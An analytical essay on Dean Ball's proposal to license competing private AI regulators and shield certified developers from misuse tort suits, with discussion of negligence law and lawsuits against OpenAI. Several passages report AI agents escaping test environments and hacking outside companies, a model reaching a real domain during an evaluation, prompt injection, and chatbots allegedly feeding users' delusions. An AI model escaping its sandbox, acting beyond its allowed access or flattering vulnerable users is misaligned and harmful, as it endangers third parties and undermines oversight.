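# Dean Ball's Proposal for the Private Governance of Frontier AI: Licensed Private Regulators and a Shield from Tort Suits

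## How the proposal works: licenses, certificates and a shield from lawsuits

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on technology policy who has led a policy team at OpenAI since July 2026. In April 2025, while a fellow at three research organizations (Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation), he published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a few firms build. Ball proposed that government license competing private bodies to write safety and security standards for those firms and check that the firms meet them. Firms would join by choice. In return, a certified firm could not be sued in tort for harm caused by someone's misuse of its model, unless the firm had behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

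By July 2025 Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on AI. According to the *Biography* on his website, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan while there. He then returned to think-tank work, and in June 2026 he announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would become OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures. He still held that post in November 2026, when OpenAI published his lecture *The Silent Consensus*. His shield would protect OpenAI, among other firms, though he designed it more than a year before he took the job.

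Before the paper, Ball proposed nearly the same system with a much wider shield from lawsuits in an essay in Hyperdimensional that spring. He added that he had neither drafted nor reviewed any bill on the subject. California's legislature has since passed SB 813, a bill that contains a related system, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

### Some terms from tort law

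A tort is a wrongful act, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Suppose a garage services a car's brakes, the brakes fail the next day, and the car hits a pedestrian. If the mechanic forgot to tighten a fitting, the garage was negligent because it failed to take the care a reasonable person would take to prevent foreseeable harm. If the mechanic saw brake fluid pooling on the floor and handed back the keys anyway, a court might well find gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care.

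Now suppose the mechanic did everything right, but a brake cylinder had a hidden crack when it left the factory. In much of American law the cylinder's maker is strictly liable, meaning the pedestrian can recover damages from the maker no matter how carefully it inspected its parts.

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects anyone who meets set conditions from a kind of liability. For example, a statute might bar lawsuits against a garage for negligent brake work if the garage passed a state inspection that year. Ball's proposal works the same way, but with a private audit instead of a state inspection. It also addresses a different kind of harm, which begins when a customer puts a sound product to wrongful use.

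Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Ball would prefer that Congress enact the scheme so that the same rule would apply nationwide. But he designed it so that a single state could adopt it first, and the same private bodies could then work across state lines.

### From license to shield

A legislature would first authorize a government commission to license private regulators, which Ball calls "private governance bodies". An applicant would have to show technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. Ball wants the commission to license several, so that they compete on cost, standards and methods of checking compliance.

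In the federal version, some seats on the commission would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the head of the White House science office. Congress and the President would appoint the other members, ideally from outside government, such as from universities. For a state version, Ball suggests the attorney general and the leaders of public research universities. The earlier essay would have let an attorney general do the licensing alone.

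Ball describes the commission's powers as "significant and narrow". It can approve or reject applicants, investigate private regulators and the firms they certify, and revoke licenses. He would not give it broad power to make rules, because he fears mission creep and political interference. For the same reason, he would limit the system to physical injury and loss of property, the harms that tort law mainly deals with. He argues that if legislators also wanted private regulators to police algorithmic bias, they should add a matching shield against civil rights claims.

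Ball wants the review of applications to focus narrowly on technical capability, but he also requires independence from industry, which is not a technical matter. He suggests possible ways to secure that independence, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry, but does not commit to any of them.

With licensed regulators in place, a developer can opt in. It picks a regulator, submits to that regulator's published standards for safety and security, and receives a certificate if it meets them. The regulator audits it once a year. Ball leaves the content of the standards to the regulators, but he lists the kind of work he hopes to encourage:

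- checking training data for security vulnerabilities
- hardening models against "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get around a model's safeguards
- monitoring use for illicit requests
- giving government early access to models for national security tests

A developer can choose not to take part and remain exposed to lawsuits as usual. In the essay, Ball added that a developer could leave at any time but would lose its shield from lawsuits.

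The certificate then shields the developer from tort suits, to an extent described below. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to renew its license. Ball does not specify how often.

The shield does not protect conduct that, in Ball's words, would "legally qualify as reckless, deceitful, or grossly negligent." Among claims that depend on fault, it therefore bars only those for ordinary negligence. It would also bar strict liability claims, which need no proof of fault, since Ball writes of "all tort liability" for misuse.

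Ball doesn't explain how courts would apply this exception. "Legally qualify" suggests that a judge or jury decides. If so, an injured person could still sue by alleging gross negligence, and a certified firm would have to defend itself at least through the early stages. The firm would often have a strong defense, because a plaintiff would struggle to show an extreme departure from reasonable care by a developer that had passed an audit a few months earlier.

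The last two elements let developers lose their protection. A private regulator can revoke a developer's certificate for failing to comply with its standards. The commission can revoke the license of a private regulator that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring its clients' lapses, and every developer that regulator certified then loses the shield. Ball does not say whether a developer that loses its certificate can be sued for harm already done, including any injuries that brought the lapse to light.

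### Why the certificate goes to the firm

Ball's certificate covers the developer as a whole. Most earlier proposals for frontier AI regulated particular models, usually those trained with more than some threshold of computing power. Ball objects that today's threshold will soon cover ordinary models from small companies, and that developers already adjust their models almost weekly, so "the model" is a poor unit for the law to regulate.

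Ball made the fuller case with the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in a July 2025 paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They recall that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold.

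Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument is that some dangers come from how a firm operates or how models are combined, rather than from any one model. A firm might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are tolerable separately might be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has such knowledge. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes the drug more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

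Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about mandatory rules, and their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball's own scheme is voluntary and needs no spending threshold. The scope of their audit does carry over to his scheme, and it can include security, staffing, internal use of models and everything the firm releases.

This is persuasive as an account of what an auditor should examine, but less obviously right as a rule about who may sue. An injured person has been harmed by a particular model, while the firm's certificate covers everything the firm releases before the next audit, including a model released the week after the auditors leave. A private regulator could demand to test each major release first, and Ball expects regulators to develop tests for models, but none of his seven elements requires such a test.

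### What the shield covers

In the paper's list of elements, certified developers receive protection "from all tort liability related to misuse by others that results in tortious harm." Ball then marks out what stays open to suit:

- **Claims under statutes.** The shield does not touch civil rights law, consumer protection law, environmental law or other liability that a legislature has created.
- **Ordinary corporate torts.** A visitor who slips in the lobby, or a worker hurt on the job, can sue as before.
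- **Harm from the developer's own use of a model.** If a company runs a model internally and the model injures outsiders, the outsiders keep their claim.

The person who misused the model gets no protection either, and prosecutors lose none of their powers.

The paper's shield is much narrower than the one in the essay, in which Ball offered certified developers safe harbor from all tort liability in the state, with the same exception for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. A reader commented under the essay that a full exemption went too far, because no set of standards could anticipate every risk and firms needed a reason to care about outcomes. The narrower shield answers part of that objection, whether or not it prompted the change, because a developer would still be liable for carelessness in its own operations.

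### Cases at the boundary

The easiest case is the one Ball designed the shield for, in which a customer uses a model to commit fraud and the victims want to sue the developer. Ball compares the developer to a telephone company, which the victims of phone fraud cannot sue. He also imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under his scheme, those victims could pursue the fraudster, and they could sue a certified developer that had behaved recklessly, for example by ignoring repeated warnings about that customer. They could no longer sue on the grounds that a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the pattern that day and cut the customer off.

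Ball also gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from its secure test environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. He writes that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability for this." In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside companies. Kahn and Forlini (2026) described these events in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, as did Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Under the paper, companies harmed in this way by a developer's own testing could sue even if the developer was certified, whereas under the essay they could have done so only by proving recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

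The answer is much harder if the facts change slightly. In late July Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates OpenAI's models, reported a mishap to OpenAI, which later described it. Irregular had told the models to break into a fictional target in a simulated network, and that they had no internet access. But the environment was misconfigured, the target's name matched a real domain, and a model reached that domain. Irregular was doing what OpenAI had engaged it to do, so it is hardly a customer misusing a product. Yet OpenAI was not running the model itself, and Ball's example of a developer's own use is an internal deployment. If the owner of such a domain suffered damage and sued, the paper would give a court little guidance.

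Ball limits the shield to harm "arising from user misuse", so it does not cover errors for which no person is to blame. If a customer asks an AI agent to tidy up a company's records and the agent deletes them, or a model gives a patient a wrong dose, the injured person can sue. This leaves developers with a large exposure to lawsuits. In the essay, Ball called tort liability a danger above all to those building agents, but the paper would not protect a developer whose agent blunders while carrying out a legitimate task. Paul Hebert, a ChatGPT user, filed what may be a suit of roughly this type in San Francisco in May 2026. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that the product itself did him psychological harm. OpenAI could reply that he misused it, and the case would then depend on the meaning of "misuse", which Ball never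 defines.

The word "misuse" has already appeared in litigation over a death. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life (Arshad 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In a filing that Futurism quotes, OpenAI's lawyers answered that his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also argued he had violated the terms of use and worked around the safety filters, and that the model had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family disputes this account.

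Ball's proposal leaves unclear whether the shield would bar such a suit. He describes the problem he wants to solve as customers misusing a model and harming third parties, which would exclude a user's own death. But his description of the shield does not limit who the victim may be, so a court that adopted OpenAI's argument could treat the suit as one about misuse and dismiss it unless the family proved something worse than negligence. The outcome would also depend on who defines misuse. If breaking the terms of use were enough, each developer could widen its own immunity by rewriting its terms. A statute would have to settle both points, most simply by defining misuse as wrongful conduct toward someone else.

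Even that definition would leave mixed cases. In April 2026 a plaintiff using the name Doe sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT user accused of stalking, alleging that the chatbot had fed the user's delusions. As Watwe reported in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, Doe brings claims for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The Unfair Competition Law claim is statutory and would survive Ball's shield. The shield's effect on the other three would depend on whether the user had misused the chatbot or the chatbot had made the user worse, and both could be true.

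Ball's wording also varies. He writes of "customer misuse" in his abstract, "misuse by others" in the seven elements and "user misuse" in the section on liability. The difference matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. The attacker is one of the "others" but need not be a customer or a user. Ball's main illustration in the essay is a prompt injection that causes an imaginary company's model to leak the data of hundreds of millions of people. Whether those people could sue a certified developer for ordinary negligence would depend on which of the three phrases the legislature copied.

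### Weaker versions

Ball regards full protection from misuse suits as the best inducement to join, but he offers legislators two ways to soften it.

One option is a ceiling on the safe harbor, which might apply only to incidents with less than, for example, $500 million in property damage, or with fewer than some number of deaths. Above the ceiling, the developer would have weaker protection or none. Ball concedes in a footnote that damage is difficult to estimate without a lawsuit, so the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate it before any suit. The statute would also have to define a single incident. If Ball's 10,000 fraud victims lost $50,000 each, their losses would total $500 million, so they could sue if the fraud counted as one incident but not if each loss counted separately.

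The other is a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a court would accept as true until evidence showed otherwise. Ball suggests this presumption for harms above the ceiling, or as a replacement for the whole safe harbor. If it replaced the safe harbor, it could cover every tort claim against the developer, whether or not misuse was involved.

A rebuttable presumption of care would cover more kinds of suit but give much less protection in each. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption adds little unless the statute demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it. It would add nothing in a strict liability case, where care is no defense. The practical benefit would come mostly from showing a jury a government-backed certificate. Ball accepts that some developers might then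 decline to join, but he thinks the broader spirit of the scheme would survive, especially if Congress enacted it nationwide.

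## Why Ball opposes governing misuse through negligence suits

Ball's case against negligence suits grew out of the debate over SB 1047, which California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. An early version of the bill required a developer either to certify under penalty of perjury that a large model lacked any "hazardous capability" or to train it under a list of safeguards, including a way to shut it down.

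Ball criticized this version in an email that Marginal Revolution published in April 2024 as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never be used in a crime, and he doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had been required to promise that about their computers. He also thought the bill would make it nearly impossible to release the most capable models openly, because a developer cannot monitor or cut off people who run a model on their own machines.

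In August 2024 legislators dropped the threat of perjury from the bill and replaced its duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", a term from negligence law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Ball later praised one part of the bill on Lawfare's podcast, calling transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry, partly because it would have helped to clarify what reasonable care meant.

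The veto left ordinary negligence law in place, and Ball came to see that law as the larger problem. He set out the first version of his private governance scheme in the Hyperdimensional essay *Putting Private Governance into Action*. He wrote there that a year earlier he would not have counted tort liability among the major risks to AI innovation, but that he now saw it "as among the most severe risks", though he could be wrong.

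### The liability series of February 2025

Ball had spent the months before that essay reading the history of American tort law, which he recounts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. Until the mid-twentieth century, buyers and sellers mostly settled by contract who would pay when something went wrong. Then a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi, extended strict liability to manufactured products. They expected a "race to the top" in which companies would invest in safety and insure against the remaining accidents.

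Ball calls the result a failure, though he grants that the evidence on lives saved is mixed. He blames it for malpractice premiums rising 30% a year around 1980, vaccine makers leaving the market, and towns closing recreation programs because they could not get insurance.

Ball's opening example is weaker than he suggests. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, to a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. Ball presents this as a jury overruling the experts, and lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that consider the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. But in 2015 that organization's own cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, so experts disagreed.

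Most of this history also counts against strict liability, but SB 1047 relied on negligence, which Ball himself calls much more lenient. He answers that legal limits on liability tend to erode, so a narrow rule for AI would broaden over time.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball notes that software companies have mostly escaped tort suits because their terms of service disclaim liability and because nobody has settled what a careful programmer must do. He thought AI might end that, and he saw three ways the industry could respond. It could defend the status quo in 50 state legislatures and hope that judges went along. It could accept a compromise, such as oversight by a regulator, possibly a private one, in return for a safe harbor, or it could try something new.

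Ball himself suggested having AI systems negotiate contracts. A florist and a hospital that wanted to use the same AI agent would each have an AI bargain with the developer's AI over who pays for which accidents, and the florist would get more generous terms than the hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. Ball conceded that this would not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while doing research with an AI scientist. By the spring essay, he had adopted a version of the compromise.

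### People who signed no contract

A reader commenting on the second essay pointed out that a bystander injured by an AI system has never agreed to anything. The reader argued that someone must bear the loss, and that it seems wrong to leave it with the blameless party when the developer was careless and could have prevented the harm more easily. If lawsuits cost too much, the reader added, legislators should make them cheaper, since high costs hurt the victim more than the developer.

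Ball was impatient in his replies to a reader on Hyperdimensional. He said that safety advocates "myopically obsess" about third parties, and that contracts can cover some of the harms to them. He suspected that, apart from catastrophes, the harms contracts could not cover were relatively rare. He also asked why anyone was so confident in negligence suits when empirical research casts doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions. The reader agreed that negligence suits might do little about the most extreme risks, but still thought they were one of the better tools available.

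This objection applies even more to the April paper than to the essay that prompted it. A misuse shield removes the claims of fraud victims and other third parties, and the paper provides no contract or fund to compensate them.

### The comparison with telephones and electricity

Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform technology, like the telephone network or the power grid. In his view, a power company may be liable when its neglected lines start a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity, just as a phone company isn't liable for fraud committed over the phone. He argues that making AI developers pay for misuse would, in the limit, make them pay for "the negative externalities of civilization itself."

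That describes strict liability better than negligence. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however much harm its customers do. The comparison also omits, as Ball partly acknowledges, the regulation that accompanies this protection. Many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Unlike a phone company, which has no choice about being regulated, an AI developer could decline certification and face lawsuits without the shield.

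AI developers can also monitor conversations and refuse requests, whereas phone companies do not screen what callers say. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI now says in its defense that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report.

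Ball accepts that developers have this power. He lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only they can take primary responsibility for, and he says that any sound system must make them bear some of the cost of misuse. He wants an auditor, rather than a jury, to judge how well they do the monitoring.

### Whether every harm is foreseeable

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts that this limit would protect an AI developer, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. The finder fences it off and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone does with intelligence from then on.

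The seller would not be liable under negligence law, because a plaintiff must prove more than foreseeability. The plaintiff must show that the seller owed the victim a duty, failed to take a reasonable precaution, and by that failure caused the injury closely enough for the law to count it. A seller who knows that some drinkers will commit murder is not careless merely for selling water. It might be different if he served another cup to a customer who had just said whom he was going to kill.

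OpenAI now relies on the duty requirement, which limits negligence claims. American courts do not usually require one person to warn others about what someone else may do, but they make an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten a particular victim. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues that this exception does not extend to chatbot developers. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company makes a similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

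If judges accept this argument, developers will get much of the protection Ball wants without submitting to any audit. A rejection would give more support to his worry about expanding liability.

### Standards written by judges and juries

Ball also objects that judges and juries with no special knowledge would decide what reasonable care means, and so would write the first real standards for frontier AI. The questions they took up would depend on which lawsuits happened to reach them. He fears that "one case, one court, one bad ruling" could set American developers back by many months in their competition with China.

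Ball also points out that almost all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts provide little guidance. This somewhat weakens his complaint about juries setting standards, because they would decide few cases. But firms would still have to guess what a jury might do, and those guesses could affect their behavior as much as a verdict would.

Ball later made a good argument for tort suits. In *For All Issues So Triable*, published in Hyperdimensional in August 2025, he discussed the Raine family's suit against OpenAI over their son's suicide. One underlying issue was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Ball observed that the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and SB 1047 do not mention it. Researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help make a biological weapon than for deciding how it should talk to a troubled teenager.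 He wrote that the suit looked like "the tort system working as designed", because courts deal with harms that have happened, while regulators and researchers often worry about the wrong harms.

Juries can also use industry practice as a starting point. A company can already show them that it followed that practice, and they may decide that the practice was too lax. The reader who raised the problem of bystanders thought juries should have this power when an industry writes its own standards, but was much more open to an arrangement with public oversight. Ball intends his private regulators to be that kind of arrangement.

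### Rich defendants and open models

Lawyers prefer to sue whoever can pay. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Westerners, using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and it injured someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, even if it played only a small part in the harm. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* presents a similar puzzle about an AI sales agent that defames its employer's competitors. The employer told the agent to be more aggressive, a startup built it, and another company built the underlying model.

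Anthropic's wealth would make it a tempting defendant, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless and that this caused the injury. That wealth also matters to victims, because a careless model developer may be the only party that can compensate them if the startup is beyond the reach of American courts and the user has no money. Another reader of Ball's series, who considered misuse a complicated problem, likewise thought developers should not escape liability entirely when the user cannot pay.

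Ball's second worry is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because a developer can always guard a model better by keeping it on its own servers, Ball infers that a court could always call an open release careless, so open developers would in effect face strict liability. That inference goes too far. A reasonable firm does not have to take a safer option just because one exists, and a court could weigh the benefits of open release to researchers and small companies. Still, the problem is real, and private regulators would face it too, because an open-weight developer usually cannot monitor use. Ball suggests that such developers could have their own standards.

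He adds that the tort system wastes money. By his account, about 50% of what defendants pay reaches victims and the rest goes to lawyers and administration, whereas the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers about 85%. He cites a 2003 Congressional Budget Office primer for the 50% figure. That figure is plausible for the period, when the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin put the share at 46%, but it is old and covers all kinds of torts. He gives no separate source for the 85%.

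Even if both figures are right, they support a liability shield paired with a compensation fund, whereas Ball proposes a shield without one. The vaccine program's fund pays people for certain injuries without proof that anyone was at fault. Under Ball's proposal, a victim whose negligence claim was blocked by the shield would receive nothing from the developer.

### Fear of disclosure

One more argument appears in the spring essay but not in the paper. Suppose a developer discovers a danger that nobody outside the company knows about. The harm is very unlikely but would be disastrous, and preventing it would be expensive. The developer then has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later argue in court that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

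This is Ball's best argument, and Ramakrishnan, a leading defender of negligence law, agrees with much of it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on those developers to discover the risks.

But Ball's shield would not remove the incentive to avoid looking for dangers. It has an exception for recklessness, which often depends on what a company knew. A certified developer could lose its protection if it found a grave danger and did nothing, but might keep it if it never looked. Only an auditor that insisted on looking would solve this. A private regulator could act as that auditor, but a legislature could also require such audits without taking away anyone's right to sue.

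### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan, who wrote with Ball about regulating AI firms as a whole, defends negligence as the main basis for suits over general-purpose models. He thinks a flexible duty of care works better than a specialized rule because the same model may act as an adviser, a tool or an agent in thousands of settings. Product liability law, for example, fits poorly when a company uses a model internally or releases its weights.

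He also thinks negligence better accounts for benefits that the developer does not collect. A model might help thousands of scientists, who pay a small subscription, and one fraudster. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the fraud, though it earns only a fraction of the value of the science, so it might withhold a model that does much more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take a sensible precaution. This addresses Ball's fear that developers would have to pay for all of civilization's misdeeds, without shielding them from tort suits.

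Ramakrishnan would extend negligence in two ways. Courts would sometimes compensate people for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. They would also let a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may expect. Ball could cite both changes as evidence that liability tends to grow. But Ramakrishnan also concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government or neutral outside experts urgently need power to check developers in advance. Both he and Ball think such experts are needed, but Ramakrishnan does not offer developers immunity in return.

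The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for harm their models cause even when they have been careful. In a law review article on strict liability and punitive damages, he argues that negligence fails because a victim must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, so a developer might take every known precaution and still impose a serious risk on the public. Strict liability would make the developer consider that risk when deciding whether to release the model. Because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, Weil would also have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster.

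In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil warned that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would leave a regulatory vacuum. He and Ball both believe that ordinary liability deters catastrophes poorly, but Weil would strengthen it, while Ball would rely on auditors.

Strict liability has problems too. Ramakrishnan's example of the scientists applies directly to it, and courts have usually reserved it for abnormally dangerous activities that threaten physical harm. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* favors extending strict liability to AI but acknowledges that limit, which might leave out victims of fraud or data theft. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule in favor of different rules for different uses and harms.

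### The suits in late 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Thirty of them were new suits over Tumbler Ridge. More have followed. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health.

The Tumbler Ridge suits would test the shield most directly. A user hurt other people, and the victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attack. If OpenAI had held a certificate under Ball's scheme, the ordinary negligence claims would probably have failed at the outset, and the plaintiffs would have had to show something worse than ordinary negligence. According to Edelson (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, the complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify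 the police and that the company did nothing when the shooter opened a second account. A jury might call that gross negligence, which the shield would not cover. The shield presumably would not cover knowingly helping an attacker either.

In early December, while OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending, a federal judge ordered the company to release the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, as The News International reported in *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The Florida State University suits raise much the same question about the shield, but the plaintiffs there may have more trouble proving gross negligence if OpenAI is right that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

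In other cases, as in the Doe stalking suit, misuse by the user is hard to separate from harm to the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to kill him. Two suits over a murder-suicide may raise similar questions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss one of them in favor of a parallel state case, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm involved in the suit. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and does not show that OpenAI was careless.

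In his essay on the Raine case, Ball wrote that the case was not the kind of suit he had in mind when he criticized the tort system. He stood by those criticisms and warned that unchecked liability could still crush the American AI industry. But he now called for legislation to guide judges in applying tort law to AI, and said that this legislation "would not be a liability shield for AI developers".

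He then drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would have Congress declare the tort tradition "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. Judges and juries would consider how a developer had released a model and who had real control over it when the harm occurred, which addresses Ball's worry about open-weight models. The section on tort suits creates no new defense and no presumption in anyone's favor. The bill would also require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, the part of SB 1047 he had liked.

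## Whether competing private regulators would keep developers careful

If most negligence suits over misuse disappear, private regulators and the commission that licenses them have to keep developers careful. Ball spends a good part of the paper explaining why he did not give that job to a single government agency.

### Why Ball wants several regulators

Ball starts from public choice economics, which looks at the incentives of the people who run and lobby a regulator. Ball worries about pressure from other industries and professions at least as much as the usual concern, that an agency will end up serving the firms it oversees. Lawyers, hospitals, universities, banks and media companies may lose business to AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball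 thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

Ball's other objections are practical. Regulating AI will probably require using AI, and agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress also underfunds work that both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has outdated computer systems and too little money.

Developers may also be reluctant to tell a government agency what they know, for fear that it would use their secrets against them. Antitrust law makes it risky for them to share safety information directly with each other, so they need an intermediary. Ball notes that the Frontier Model Forum, which developers founded, already serves as one. He thinks the British and American AI safety institutes hired experts, so he does not claim that government can't.

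A single private regulator would avoid some of these problems, but Ball wants several. He expects competition to slow the usual growth in the complexity and cost of rules. Regulators could also specialize, for example in open-weight models or in startups that sell agents. Above all, he hopes that AI will make new kinds of regulation possible, such as tests that AI systems write or agents that monitor a developer continuously. Nobody knows which methods will work, so he wants several organizations to try different ones.

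The argument about experiments is the most convincing. The others partly apply to Ball's own commission, which would need public money and staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one. Interest groups could lobby it over licenses. It could also investigate certified firms, so their secrets might still reach the government.

### What Ball changed in the idea of regulatory markets

Ball credits much of the idea to Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which Ball's shield could cover. In their design, government would require every company in a given field to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Ball would instead make joining voluntary and offer the liability shield as the reward.

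Ball also drops Hadfield and Clark's requirement that government set the outcomes every regulator must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Under that requirement, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of their proposal, already made this point. Where no good numerical target exists, an expert group could apply a general principle. For biological weapons, the group might ask whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence that attackers can't get dangerous help from a model.

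Ball suggests that lawmakers could set targets later, once they have data on incidents. Until then, each regulator would write its own standards, and a developer could choose the regulator with the easiest ones.

### The danger of the laxest regulator

Ball sees the danger of a race to the bottom among private regulators, and a California legislative committee later warned of a similar one under SB 813. His answer is to penalize every company that a failed regulator oversees. Suppose Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C because it is known to be lenient. If C oversees B poorly and B's models cause a major harm, the commission can revoke C's license, and A loses its shield from tort suits along with B. That risk should deter both companies from choosing C.

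Whether they would depends on the numbers. A lax regulator pays when

S > p × V

where S is what the developer saves each year, p is the added yearly chance of revocation, and V is the value of the protection it would lose.

Ball gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the lax regulator saves a developer $40 million a year in testing and delays, and the shield is worth $300 million a year. If a developer that lost the shield needed three years to regain it, the loss would cost $900 million. A 5% yearly chance of that loss costs $45 million a year on average, slightly more than the saving, so the developer should choose a stricter regulator. The table changes one assumption at a time.

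| Invented case | Chance of revocation (p) | Protection lost (V) | Average yearly cost (p × V) | Does the lax regulator pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer goes three years without the shield | 5% | $900 million | $45 million | No |
| Developer regains the shield in four months | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Commission revokes licenses one-fifth as often | 1% | $900 million | $9 million | Yes |
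| Developer also faces $2 billion in past claims | 5% | $2.9 billion | $145 million | No |

Ball's own essay makes the four-month case plausible. He wrote that an innocent client could find another regulator, while the guilty developer would probably struggle to. That is fair to the innocent client, but it also lets a developer confident in its own safety choose a cheap, lax regulator without risking much.

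The commission might also hesitate to revoke C's license. If C had certified most of the industry, revocation would expose most frontier developers to lawsuits because of one client's failure. A lax regulator would therefore become harder to punish as it became more popular. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and says he designed it that way so that the commission would use it only for serious misconduct. Developers could then expect a regulator to go unpunished for less serious laxity.

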